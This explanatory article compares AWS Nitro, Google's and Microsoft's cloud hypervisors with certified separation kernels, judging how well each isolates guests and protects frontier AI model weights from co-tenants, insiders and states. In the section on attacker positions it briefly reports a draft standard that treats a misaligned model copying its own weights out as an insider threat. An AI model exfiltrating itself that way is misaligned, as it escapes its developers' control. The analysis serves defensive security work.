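# AWS Nitro and other cloud hypervisors compared with certified separation kernels

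## What separation kernels and cloud hypervisors are meant to do

A separation kernel is a minimal piece of system software that does nothing except divide one computer into isolated partitions and limit the flow of information between them to what a fixed policy permits. Each partition has its own share of memory, processor time and devices. Aircraft makers and defence agencies use separation kernels where they cannot accept a leak or a fault spreading between two programs on the same chip. A hypervisor similarly runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, so that a cloud provider can rent parts of a server (the host) to customers who have no reason to trust each other. Each virtual machine, with the operating system and programs inside it, is called a guest.

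Separation kernels and cloud hypervisors developed separately but have become more alike. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has reduced its hypervisor and moved much of the work to dedicated hardware, a design it calls the Nitro System. Since June 2026, it has also shipped a small isolation component, backed by a machine-checked mathematical proof, on one line of processors. These changes matter to companies that train the most capable AI models because they keep those models' learned parameters, called frontier weights, on large fleets of servers that often belong to someone else.

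### Several machines inside one

*Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) introduced the separation kernel in a criticism of how secure operating systems were then designed. Designers put all the security-critical code into one kernel, which enforced a single policy on everything, usually the military rule that information may move from a low classification to a high one but never down. Ordinary functions often had to break this rule. For example, a print spooler has to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the rule then forbids it to delete the lower-classified files after printing them. Designers therefore exempted the spooler as a "trusted process", and with each such exemption the proof about the kernel covered less of the system's security.

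Rushby instead imagined giving each user a separate computer, connected only to a shared file server by a dedicated line. Only the file server then needs checking, because secrets have no other path between users.

His worked example is an encryption device that sits between a computer and a network. A "red" component receives readable data from the computer, a "black" component faces the network, and a cryptographic unit sits on the line between them. Red and black also have to exchange packet headers, so a second line bypasses the cryptographic unit, and a small program called a censor checks that the traffic on it looks like legitimate protocol messages. If these lines are the only connections between the four components, no readable user data can reach the network except any small amount that gets past the censor, even if the red software is too large to verify.

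A separation kernel is meant to save the cost of separate boxes by running all four components on a single processor. To each component, the shared machine is indistinguishable from a box of its own. The kernel's only security policy is the list of permitted lines. The virtual machine monitors of the 1970s, the ancestors of today's hypervisors, gave each user an exact copy of the underlying hardware. A separation kernel doesn't need to provide exact copies, but it must provide communication channels between some of its partitions.

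The kernel that Rushby described, built at a British defence laboratory for a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, occupied about 5,000 words of memory including its data. Each partition had a permanent, fixed block of memory, and each program ran until it yielded the processor. The designers also banned direct memory access, which lets a disk or network device read and write memory without going through the processor, because devices on that machine used absolute addresses that bypassed the memory protection. Cloud servers cannot operate with such a ban or with a fixed list of partitions.

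### Four requirements and a formula

Zhao (2015), in *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels*, lists four properties that designers now ask of such a kernel:

- Data isolation: a program in one partition can neither change another partition's programs or private data nor command its devices.
- Control of information flow: data moves between partitions only from an authenticated source to authenticated recipients, over channels that the configuration names. The policy amounts to a matrix with a row and a column for each partition, where each entry gives the permitted mode of flow, such as read or write.
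- Cleaning of shared resources: when two partitions take turns on the same resource, the kernel scrubs it between turns, and neither partition's use of it affects the service that the other receives.
- Containment of faults: a crash or a break-in in one partition stays there.

The property behind the middle two is noninterference: what one partition does or holds makes no difference to what another can observe, except through permitted flows. A machine with two partitions, Red and Black, is enough to write it down. Let $B(X)$ stand for everything Black can observe when the whole machine is in state $X$. Suppose Red executes an operation that takes the machine from state $X$ to state $Y$. Then isolation requires

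$$B(X) = B(Y).$$

Suppose the state consists of three numbers: Red's memory, Black's memory, and a count of free disk blocks that both can read. Red writes a 7 into its own memory, and the state goes from (3, 5, 100) to (7, 5, 100). Black can read (5, 100) before and after, so the condition holds. Red then saves a file, and the state becomes (7, 5, 99). Black can now read (5, 99), so the condition fails. Red can send Black a secret one bit at a time by choosing whether to save a file, without ever touching Black's memory.

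A second condition covers Black's own operations: their effect on Black's view may depend only on that view. Add the requirement that Black's view also settles which operation Black runs next, and the general result follows by induction. Take any sequence of operations $\alpha$ from a starting state $s$, and let $\alpha'$ be the same sequence with all of Red's operations deleted. Then

$$B(\mathrm{run}(s, \alpha)) = B(\mathrm{run}(s, \alpha')).$$

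Everything visible to the Black partition is exactly as it would be if the Red partition had never run. Rushby imposed similar conditions on devices and interrupts, which earlier verification methods had left out.

This formula forbids all communication, but real systems need some. Rushby dealt with this by "cutting the wires" on paper. Any software channel is a shared object that one side writes and the other reads. The verifier replaces that object with two unconnected ones, one for each side, and tries to prove that the altered system is fully isolated. If the proof succeeds, the channel that was cut was the only one.

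A proof of this kind covers only what the state $X$ includes. If $X$ leaves out the processor's caches, the small fast memories that hold recently used data, the theorem does not cover them. Nemati (2017), in *Secure System Virtualization*, built an attack that measured cache effects to cross a partition boundary, and it invalidated verification that had assumed a machine without caches.

### How a hypervisor divides a server

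Modern processors do much of a hypervisor's isolation work in hardware. An ordinary operating system gives each program its own range of addresses and keeps page tables that translate them into locations in memory. A hypervisor adds a second set of tables. The guest's tables translate a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address, and the hypervisor's tables translate that into a real one. Arm calls this second step stage-two translation, and Intel and AMD have their own names for it. Two guests can both use "page 4" while the hypervisor's tables map one to real page 9,000 and the other to real page 12,000. If a guest's stage-two tables don't map a page, no instruction the guest executes can read that page, even if an attacker fully controls the guest.

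Devices must be confined too, because a network card with direct memory access bypasses the processor's tables. An input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) sits between devices and memory and checks each device's requests against its own tables. With an IOMMU, a hypervisor can give a guest a real network card and still confine the card to that guest's pages. The 1981 designers had no such unit, so they banned direct memory access.

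Software writes the tables, and the hardware enforces whatever they contain, so a single wrong entry can expose one guest's memory to another. In an ordinary design, the hypervisor can also map any guest's page into its own address space at any time, so whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every guest on the host.

Writing those tables, switching the processor between guests and scrubbing pages before reuse takes little code. A general-purpose hypervisor also imitates disks, network cards and boot firmware so that unmodified operating systems will start. It drives the real hardware, schedules competing guests, moves running guests between servers, takes snapshots, and lets administrators log in and debug. Many cloud hosts got all this by pairing a hypervisor with a complete copy of Linux. The Linux source has tens of millions of lines, though any one build includes only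 part of them. The seL4 microkernel, by contrast, has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler by Zhao's count. Much of the extra hypervisor code handles input that a guest chooses, which makes it a natural place for an attacker to look for bugs.

Some of the gap exists because a cloud hypervisor has a harder job. In the aviation style of kernel that Zhao describes, each partition keeps its initial memory allocation for as long as the system runs. A cloud host has to create and destroy guests throughout the day on commands from a remote service. Shrinking the hypervisor doesn't remove that service or the need for software on the host to carry out its commands.

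### What has to be trusted, and how evaluators grade it

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a particular security claim to hold. For the claim "no other guest can read this guest's memory", the base includes the processor, the IOMMU, the firmware, the hypervisor and any management software that can control the hypervisor. For "nobody at the cloud provider can read it", the base also includes the provider's staff and deployment systems, unless the design prevents them from reaching the data. Rushby counted his trusted processes in the base along with the kernel. For the same reason, a tiny hypervisor controlled by a large management system has a large trusted computing base.

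Common Criteria is the international scheme for evaluating security products. A licensed laboratory checks a product against a written list of claims, and the assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, records how deeply the evaluators looked. EAL1 requires little more than functional testing. EAL4 adds a methodical review of the design, and a conventional commercial product can reach it without being rebuilt for the purpose. EAL5 and EAL6 add semi-formal design descriptions. According to Zhao, EAL7 requires formal treatment of the requirements, functional specification and high-level design, but evaluators usually confirm only informally that the code matches the low-level design. An EAL7 certificate is therefore not equivalent to a proof about the code itself. A high level also doesn't cover threats that the product's written claims leave out.

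### Why frontier weights raise the stakes

Model weights are unusually attractive to steal. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief needs only its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but on ordinary hardware they are readable in memory while the model runs, so their protection then depends on the host's isolation.

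Specialists rank this kind of engineering highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank the most important areas of work. Confidential computing, meaning hardware that protects code and data while they are in use, came fourth. A tamper-proof hardware module for model weights came eighth, and formal verification of security properties came ninth. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells AI security services, though the company does more testing and auditing than work in any of these three areas.

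RAND also developed the scale that most of this field now uses, which sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity and defines a matching security level for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) keeps both sets of definitions and extends the scheme from model weights to research know-how.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
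|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources and real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
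| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND describes SL5 less confidently than SL4: an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. Its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The demanding step for hypervisors is SL4, where RAND stops accepting software assurances or general-purpose hardware at critical points and wants the key protections built into hardware. SL5 adds formal verification of key hardware components.

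These levels measure an attacker's resources, and a comparison of isolation designs also needs to know where the attacker stands. Four positions matter here.

Separation between partitions directly addresses an attacker who rents a virtual machine on the same server as the target and looks for a bug in the hypervisor, or for traces the target leaves in shared hardware such as caches. A developer can mostly remove this threat by renting the whole server.

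The provider's insider works for the cloud company, or has stolen the credentials of someone who does, and relies on operator access, meaning any way for the provider's staff or services to reach customer data. Even perfect separation between guests doesn't stop this attacker if the host gives administrators a command that reads a guest's memory. RAND places insiders acting alone at SL3, but it also lists bribery, extortion and planting job candidates as attack routes, so a state can attack through an insider too.

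Another attacker might take over the guest that serves the model, perhaps through a flaw in the software that handles user requests. The weights are already readable inside that guest, so even a flawless kernel underneath would not protect them. Rushby's red and black arrangement would help, with the weights in one partition, the request handling in another, and a low-bandwidth link between them. At one megabit per second, a single terabyte takes about three months to transfer. RAND asks for hardware-enforced limits on output rate at SL4, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, would put physical bandwidth limits around every enclosure that holds weights. The draft also counts a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, and such a model would start from much the same position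 as an attacker who controls the guest.

Someone with physical access can open the server, probe the connections between chips or swap a component. Proofs about a kernel assume that the hardware behaves as specified, so they do not cover this attacker. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run the models, to protect weights even when the host is compromised or the hardware is under physical attack. They note that the threat models of current commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks.

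## How AWS Nitro works and the case that it isolates well enough

AWS built its early cloud servers on Xen, an open-source hypervisor, paired with a complete copy of Linux. The hypervisor had a fairly simple job. AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer* explains that a guest executes most of its instructions directly on the processor. The hardware passes control to the hypervisor only when the guest tries something privileged, such as writing to a control register. The hypervisor then works out a permitted result and hands control back. Disks and network cards needed far more software. Programs called device models imitated a private disk or network card for each guest and shared the real hardware among them. They ran in a special virtual machine called "domain 0", or dom0, which contained an Amazon Linux system with privileged access to the hardware. ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware,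 reports that networking, storage and management all ran in dom0, on the same processors as the customers' guests.

An attacker who broke out of a guest through a bug in a device model could get into that Linux system and use its ordinary tools, its network connection and its control over the other guests. An administrator who logged in for maintenance had the same access.

Over several years, AWS moved dom0's functions one by one onto separate processors. The C5 servers of 2017 were the first with no dom0, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*. By then Xen had little left to do, as the chip-design company Cadence reported from a talk by an AWS engineer, so AWS replaced it with a much smaller hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization code in the Linux kernel. Most of the public detail about the resulting system comes from AWS's own whitepaper, *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro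 System* (2024), which AWS wrote to help customers decide whether to trust the system with sensitive work.

### The parts of a Nitro server

The main board of a Nitro server holds the processors and memory that customers rent. Everything that communicates with the outside runs on Nitro Cards, which plug into the board over PCIe, the standard high-speed link for expansion cards. Each card is a small computer whose chip and firmware Amazon develops. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* lists a card for networking, one for drives inside the server, and one for Elastic Block Store (EBS), a service that provides disks over the network. The cards encrypt stored data and, on recent models, network traffic between guests. Within the server, the keys are unencrypted only in the cards' own memory.

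A single card can present itself to the main board as many devices, called virtual functions, each behaving like a separate disk or network adapter. The hypervisor gives each guest its own set of virtual functions, and data then moves directly between the guest and the card.

One card, the Nitro Controller, manages the others. It is also the only management connection between the server and AWS's control plane, the remote services that carry out requests to create, change or delete customers' machines. The Controller authenticates and logs every command. AWS says it has proved that no input can cause a memory-safety error, such as reading past the end of a buffer, in the code that parses these commands.

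The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board, on the connections to stored firmware, and stops the main processors from rewriting that firmware. Elsewhere in the industry, the hypervisor usually does this, but AWS also rents "bare metal" servers with no hypervisor, where the customer's software controls the processors directly. Without the chip, a customer using one of these servers could leave altered firmware for the next customer.

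When the server starts, the Security Chip also holds the main processors in reset, so they cannot execute any instructions. The Controller starts first, from code fixed in its chip at manufacture, and takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each early stage of firmware. A Trusted Platform Module, a small chip that protects keys, helps to unlock the rest of the software only if nothing has changed. Otherwise, the rest stays encrypted and AWS takes the server out of service. The Controller signals the Security Chip to release the main processors only after checking the main board's firmware. It then presents the hypervisor to the main board as a read-only boot drive, so each start begins from a known-good copy.

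The hypervisor mainly starts and stops guests on command, divides memory and processor cores among them, and assigns their virtual functions. It also assigns accelerators such as graphics processors and handles hardware errors. It has no shell, login, network stack, general-purpose file system or peripheral drivers. An attacker cannot send it a malformed network packet because it has no code to receive one. A guest can still reach the code that handles the guest's privileged instructions, and a bug there would be serious.

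### Attaching a storage volume

Suppose an AI developer keeps a model's weights on an encrypted EBS volume and wants to attach it to a guest that is already running. A data key encrypts the volume. Another key, which exists only inside AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), encrypts the data key. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* follows the request through the system:

1. The developer sends an "attach volume" command. AWS checks the sender's identity and permissions. Several small services in the control planes for EBS and for EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, then share the work. Each service can call only the Controller commands that its own task needs.
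2. The EC2 control plane reserves a virtual disk on the server's EBS card. The EBS control plane supplies the details for reaching the storage servers, along with the encrypted data key. Neither has the data key in readable form, so neither can decrypt the weights.
3. The EBS control plane sends the encrypted data key to KMS, together with a public key that identifies this particular server. KMS decrypts the data key only if the developer has recently authorised it to, then encrypts it again with the server's public key. KMS handles the data key but not the contents of the volume.
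4. The result travels to the Nitro Controller over an encrypted connection. Only the card on that server has the matching private key, so nothing along the way can read the data key. The card decrypts it and keeps it in volatile memory while the volume stays attached.
5. The Controller tells the hypervisor to give the virtual disk to the guest, and the hypervisor signals to the guest that a new disk has appeared. The hypervisor never receives the data key.
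6. The guest reads and writes the disk as usual. The card encrypts each block on its way out, so the storage servers receive only encrypted data. The guest never receives the data key either.

Only the EBS card has both the key and the readable data. A developer can keep the card from reading files by also encrypting them inside the guest, but that puts another key in the guest's memory, where the hypervisor has to protect it.

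The public key in step 3 is a weaker point. It comes from the control plane, and AWS's walkthrough doesn't explain how KMS confirms that the key belongs to a genuine Nitro server. If KMS accepted any key it received, someone who had taken over the control plane could get KMS to encrypt the data key for a different machine. The attacker would still have to wait for the developer to authorise an attachment. Someone who steals the developer's credentials can skip all of this and attach the volume to another guest.

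### One-way communication and live updates

Under AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components accept management commands and return results but never open a management connection themselves. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private channel, and the Controller waits for commands from the control plane. Logs and performance figures stay on the server until the control plane retrieves them. An outgoing connection attempt can therefore only come from a bug or an intruder, and AWS designed the system to block it and raise an alarm.

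To reach the rest of AWS, an attacker who had escaped from a guest and taken over the hypervisor would have to break into a Nitro Card across the PCIe link and then connect outward from there. AWS says it would very likely detect and block both steps, but it gives no test results to support this.

The rule gives less protection against an attacker who wants data already on the server. An attacker who controls the hypervisor may be able to read neighbouring guests' memory without contacting a Nitro Card. If the attacker instead controls a guest that serves a model, they can send the weights out over that guest's own network connection, which must carry outgoing traffic for the service to work. AWS's chief executive announced in December 2026 that the seventh generation of Nitro Cards supports up to 1.6 terabits per second, in a keynote partly reproduced in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas,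 2026). At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take five seconds, compared with three months over a one-megabit-per-second link.

AWS can replace the whole hypervisor under running guests, and update each card separately, with almost no interruption, so it doesn't have to delay a security fix to avoid restarting customers' machines. AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* requires every change to be reviewed by at least one other engineer or stakeholder and by an experienced EC2 engineer from a dedicated review programme. After automated tests, a pipeline signs the software with a key that nobody can use outside the pipeline. AWS then releases the update in waves across its regions, and abnormal behaviour triggers an automatic rollback.

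### Who gets which cores and memory

Guests that share hardware can leak secrets through side channels, which are indirect traces such as how long an operation takes. AWS defends against this mainly by having guests share less hardware. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* gives the example of the c5.4xlarge virtual machine type, which has 32 GiB of memory and 16 virtual processors, provided by eight physical cores with two threads each. The hypervisor reserves those cores and that memory for one guest for as long as the guest runs there. The hypervisor also doesn't merge identical memory pages from different guests, which many hypervisors do to save space.

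Each core has its own level 1 and level 2 caches, so guests with separate cores don't share them. AWS names one exception, its A1 type, where guests share the level 2 cache. The larger level 3 cache serves many cores, and smaller guests may share it with their neighbours. To avoid sharing it, customers can check the processor's layout from inside the guest and choose a size that fills the whole cache. On a typical server with two Intel processors, a guest half the largest size is enough. Customers can also pay to keep others off the server.

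Burstable instances, such as the T3 and T4g types, are a bigger exception. They are cheap machines for light work, and AWS can promise their customers more processor time and memory in total than the server has. Two of these guests can use the same core, though never at the same time, and the hypervisor clears the core's leftover state at each switch. It may also move a guest's memory pages out to make room and bring them back later. The isolation of these guests therefore depends on the hypervisor cleaning up correctly every time. Nobody would serve a frontier model from a machine this small, but a developer might run a login server or a monitoring tool on one.

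The hypervisor also keeps guests' memory out of its own address space. AWS says this made Nitro immune from the start to L1 Terminal Fault, a 2018 transient execution attack, which recovers secrets from traces left by instructions the processor ran speculatively and then cancelled. Some other hypervisors needed extensive changes to stop it.

### Nitro against the four requirements

In some ways, Nitro is closer to the arrangement that inspired the separation kernel than to the kernel itself. AWS is large enough to afford the separate computers that Rushby's kernel only imitated, and it builds them as cards. The EBS card sits where Rushby put his cryptographic unit, between the readable data and the network. However, in his design the network-facing component handled only encrypted data, apart from what the censor let through. A Nitro Card uses one chip both to take in readable data from the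 guest and to communicate with the network, so a bug in its network code is much closer to that data.

Nitro comes closest to a separation kernel on data isolation. Except on burstable instance types, each guest has its own cores, memory and virtual functions, and the stage-two page tables confine it to that memory. But Nitro's partitions, unlike an aviation kernel's, aren't fixed, so the code that writes the tables has to be correct for every possible sequence of launches and shutdowns. On servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, that code is now part of the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small, formally verified component that runs beneath the hypervisor. Mulligan (2025) announced it in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

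Nitro differs most from a separation kernel in how it controls information flow. It has no fixed matrix of permitted channels between guests. Guests on the same server share no memory, so they communicate through the networking card, under rules that their owners can change at any time. Customers can also read a guest's console output through a serial port that the cards provide. These features are useful, but they prevent an evaluator from listing the permitted flows once and proving there are no others. The proof would also have to cover the software that changes the rules. The management channels inside the server look much more like a separation kernel's, because there are few of them and both ends check what passes through.

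When a guest has its own cores, there is little shared state to clean until it stops. Strict noninterference can still fail at the level 3 cache. Suppose Red and Black share one. When Red reads a lot of memory, its data pushes Black's data out of the cache, and Black's next reads take longer. If Black's view includes its own timing, then $B(X) \neq B(Y)$, even though Red never touched Black's memory. AWS argues that most known attacks depended on sharing a core. Nitro prevents guests from sharing cores except on burstable instances, where it cleans up after the sharing.

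This requirement also covers whether one partition's activity affects the service another receives, and the cards clearly helped with this. *Reinventing virtualization with the AWS Nitro System* (2020), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, reports that Nitro reduced variation in the hypervisor's delays to microseconds. One customer managed satellites and had to respond to each network packet within 150 microseconds. The post says traditional hypervisors could not meet that limit.

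The last requirement is fault containment. A crash inside one guest stays there, and a faulty peripheral driver can't bring down the hypervisor because the hypervisor has none. All the guests on a server still depend on the same hypervisor and cards, just as all partitions depend on the same separation kernel. Frequent updates add a risk that a rarely changed aviation system doesn't have, because a bad release can reach many servers. Releasing updates in waves limits the damage, but an evaluator may still finish examining one version after AWS has replaced it.

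Firmware on the Nitro cards now does most of the work dom0 did, including storage commands, encryption and networking, and it remains in the trusted computing base. The Controller's firmware is also in the trusted computing base, and an attacker who took over the Controller could supply the main board with an altered hypervisor. AWS has applied formal methods to the Controller's boot code and command parser, but it doesn't claim similar proofs for the storage and networking firmware. Xebia's *Security benefits of the Nitro architecture*, a consultancy's notes on an AWS talk, reports that some Nitro components run an operating system with remote login disabled. The whitepaper gives no code size for the firmware or the hypervisor, so outsiders can't use it to compare either with seL4's 8,700 lines of C.

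### Why AWS thinks this is enough

AWS's first argument is that physically separating the hardware makes each bug less useful to an attacker. Under Xen, a flaw in the storage software could put an attacker on the same processors as everyone's guests. On Nitro, the same flaw puts the attacker on a Nitro card, which is a separate computer. The attacker might get the keys and data passing through that card, but would need another flaw to reach the guests' processors. The separation also keeps the data that AWS's storage and network software processes out of the main processors' caches and internal buffers, which transient execution attacks target. This design only partly meets RAND's demand for dedicated hardware at SL4, because much of what the cards do depends on firmware that AWS can change.

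AWS puts even more weight on the absence of operator access. According to AWS, no person or system has a way to log in to a Nitro server, read a guest's memory or read data on its encrypted disks. Even the most privileged employees have only a limited set of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. When a subtle fault appears on a production server, AWS engineers can't log in to investigate, so they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware. AWS's willingness to accept this inconvenience suggests that it doesn't rely on trusting its staff.

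*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) notes that the restriction is also part of AWS's service terms. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023. AWS adds that the protection covers coerced disclosure, where someone forces an employee to hand over data. Customers don't have to change their software or turn anything on. These protections are a major improvement over dom0, where a login could be enough to reach customer data.

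One limit of the promise is that it describes the software running today, and AWS can replace that software while a customer's secrets are in memory. A malicious insider would have to get a harmful change past the reviewers, the tests and the signing pipeline, which is far harder than logging in and leaves records. These checks would probably stop an insider acting alone. But the hardware accepts any update with a valid signature, so AWS's internal procedures would be the main obstacle for a state with several recruits in the right teams or a government able to compel the company.

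The other limit is that the promise doesn't cover every AWS service equally. AWS says that EC2, KMS and a few other services have no technical means of operator access. For S3, a storage service where a developer might well keep model files, it says only that customers can encrypt their data so that AWS can't use the keys without their authorisation. For internal systems that may hold customer data, the same page describes extra controls on operator access, which implies that some access is possible. Model weights may therefore be less protected from AWS staff before they reach a Nitro server than while they are on it.

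AWS's remaining argument is scale. It has based every new type of virtual machine since the beginning of 2018 on Nitro, and it cites its record of isolating customers as a reason to rely on Nitro. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) counts millions of customers. By December 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) described every EC2 machine as running on Nitro. Scale pays for custom chips and a permanent security team. It also gets AWS early warning of new problems. AWS was one of the few companies that worked on Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws that affected most of the industry, before they became public.

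Anyone with a credit card can rent a guest and look for a way to escape it. After years of this exposure, the record is decent evidence that amateurs and ordinary criminals can't escape. It is much weaker evidence about the best-resourced states, which would keep a working escape secret and save it for a valuable target.

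## How Google and Microsoft divide the hypervisor's work

AWS removed dom0, a complete Linux system, from the processors that customers rent. Google and Microsoft have also moved networking and storage onto dedicated hardware, but each still runs a general-purpose operating system beneath its guests. Google uses Linux, and Microsoft uses a minimal version of Windows built for data centres. In the standard form of both designs, that operating system can read the memory of every guest on the server, so it is part of the trusted computing base. Google has also built a hypervisor that prevents Linux from reading guests' memory, but it built this for Android phones rather than its cloud. An outside laboratory has tested that hypervisor to a demanding standard.

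### Google's KVM

KVM is part of the Linux kernel, and it works with an ordinary program on the host called a virtual machine monitor. When a guest writes to the control register of a virtual disk, either KVM emulates the device inside the kernel or the monitor does it. A bug in the monitor gives an attacker control of one process, which Linux can restrict, while a bug in KVM can give the attacker control of the whole kernel and, through it, every guest on the server.

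Many KVM users pair it with QEMU, an open-source monitor that can imitate many kinds of computer, but Google wrote its own monitor. According to Honig and Porter's *7 ways we harden our KVM hypervisor at Google Cloud* (2017), Google's monitor supports a single processor architecture and relatively few devices, and its separate components are easy to test. Because Google doesn't use QEMU, QEMU bugs such as the widely reported VENOM flaw don't affect Google's guests.

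Google also reduced the part of the hypervisor that runs inside the kernel. It removed components that its guests didn't need, including a legacy mouse driver, and limited which instructions KVM emulates. Most KVM vulnerabilities known at the time were in emulation code that was in the kernel only for historical reasons. Google was moving that code out, but Honig and Porter said the work was unfinished, and it is unclear how much emulation the kernel does today.

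By 2017, Google's team had found nine vulnerabilities in KVM, about half by reading the code and half by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. In the same period, outsiders had found none that affected Google's cloud, and Google had needed no critical security patches for KVM in the three years since the beta release of its virtual machine service. This record suggests that Google tests KVM well. However, the nine vulnerabilities were in widely used kernel code, and an attacker who found another would have had good reason not to report it.

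Honig and Porter were less worried about side channels. They wrote that Google rarely saw such attacks and that the size of its cloud made them impractical, because an attacker must first get onto the same server as the target. A year later, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown. Google's current defences include core scheduling, which controls which guests may use a core's two threads at the same time. Google also took early precautions against Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby cells. Its servers refresh memory at twice the normal rate and use error-correcting memory, which repairs single-bit errors. Google shuts down any guest that may have caused a two-bit error.

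### Titan and Titanium

Titanium is Google's name for the security chips and offload hardware around the host. Google Cloud's *Titanium* lists the machine types that use it, including the C3, C4 and H4D lines. An adapter card takes over networking and storage tasks. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* explains that offload processors encrypt data sent to disks and across the network. They also check the storage commands that guests send, so a guest can't pass a malformed command directly to another company's drive.

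The Titan chip does a similar job to the Nitro Security Chip. It sits between the memory that holds a server's firmware and the components that start from it, including the main processor. It reports which firmware the server has loaded, and Google's control plane keeps the server out of service if the report doesn't match what Google expects. Titan can also reject firmware that Google once approved but now knows to be vulnerable, which stops an attacker from reintroducing a fixed flaw. Google Cloud says some server generations rely on a lockable firmware chip or a microcontroller instead of Titan.

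Google trusts the wiring between chips less than the chips themselves. An attacker with physical access could tamper with the slow connection between a separate security chip and the processor, so Google also uses Caliptra, an open-source design that builds the check into the processor's own package. Google has set its servers' IOMMUs to block rogue devices on the PCIe link and is still adding encryption to the link.

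The main processor still runs the host's Linux kernel and KVM, because the code that handles a guest's privileged instructions and writes its second-stage page tables has to run on the guest's own processor. Google nevertheless advertises that Titanium reserves "the entire CPU exclusively for your application". CIO's *YouTube, Gmail, Maps, and Search. What do they have in common?*, a promotional article, says only that many infrastructure tasks have moved. Google names a fuzzing tool that it uses on the host's "ring0", the privilege level where an operating system's kernel runs. It is unclear how much of the virtual machine monitor still runs alongside the kernel.

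Titanium therefore takes some components out of the trusted base and adds others. A customer no longer has to trust the drive maker's firmware or the network switches to keep data secret, because they handle only encrypted data, but does have to trust the firmware on the offload processors, which hold the keys. The host kernel stays in the base. The only defence Google Cloud lists against an attacker who escapes from one guest and tries to access another's memory is Confidential Computing, an option that encrypts a guest's memory and prevents the hypervisor from accessing it. Titan only stops that attacker from keeping a foothold after the server restarts.

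Google also promises to protect customers from its own staff. Administrators can't use their credentials to reach the layer beneath customers' virtual machines, and sensitive administrative actions need more than one person. Like AWS's review of updates, this should stop a single bad employee more reliably than a group working together.

Outside reviews have concentrated on the confidential products. NCC Group (2025) examined Confidential Space, a Google service for processing sensitive data in protected virtual machines, on Intel processors. It found no major vulnerabilities but did find some problems with security settings. Its earlier review of the same service excluded side channels and physical attacks. Neither review covers the ordinary KVM host. Google has also written a Common Criteria security target, the list of claims that evaluators check, for one of its Titan chips. *Titan H1D3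 Secure Microcontroller with Crypto Library v1.5.2 Security Target Lite* (2025) lists smartphones, servers and personal computers as the chip's uses, but it isn't clear whether Google's data centres use this model.

### Microsoft's root partition and Azure Boost

Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, runs underneath Windows instead of inside it. Microsoft calls each virtual machine a partition, and one of them, the root partition, has special rights. On an Azure server, the root partition runs the minimal Windows system. It drives the hardware, creates the guests and supplies their memory, much as dom0 did under Xen.

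In the standard design, a guest reads a disk by sending a request to the root partition over VMBus, a shared-memory channel. Software in the root partition performs the read and returns the data. As with dom0's device models, a bug in that software can give an attacker control over the other guests. The attacker doesn't need to break Hyper-V as well, because the root partition can already read the guests' memory.

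Azure Boost moves much of the storage and networking work onto dedicated cards, so the guest's requests no longer have to pass through Windows. This shrinks the part of the root partition that a guest can attack. The card's firmware becomes part of the trusted base, as it does with Nitro. But Windows still manages the server, so moving the data path does not by itself remove Windows's access to guest memory.

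The cards also created a compatibility problem. They present disks through NVMe, a standard interface for fast drives, but many existing guests have drivers only for Microsoft's older virtual devices. Microsoft addresses this with OpenHCL, a software layer that runs inside each virtual machine but that the guest's operating system cannot access. Oo calls this kind of software a paravisor in *OpenHCL*.

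Hyper-V can divide a virtual machine into "virtual trust levels". The *OpenHCL High Level Overview* says that the customer's operating system runs at level 0 and OpenHCL at level 2, where the operating system can't read or change it. When an old guest reads from a disk, its driver sends the same request as always. OpenHCL translates the request into an NVMe command and passes it to the card, so the customer doesn't have to change the guest. OpenHCL can also provide a virtual Trusted Platform Module and keep its keys hidden from malicious software in the guest.

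Microsoft wrote OpenHCL's virtualization code in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory-safety errors. But that code runs on top of a Linux kernel, which is mostly written in C, so OpenHCL is much larger than a separation kernel. Oo accepts this for the sake of compatibility. A smaller helper would work for guests that can use it, but Windows and older versions of Linux need more support. Microsoft's *Announcing the open sourcing of OpenHCL* reports that over 1.5 million virtual machines ran with OpenHCL in a single month.

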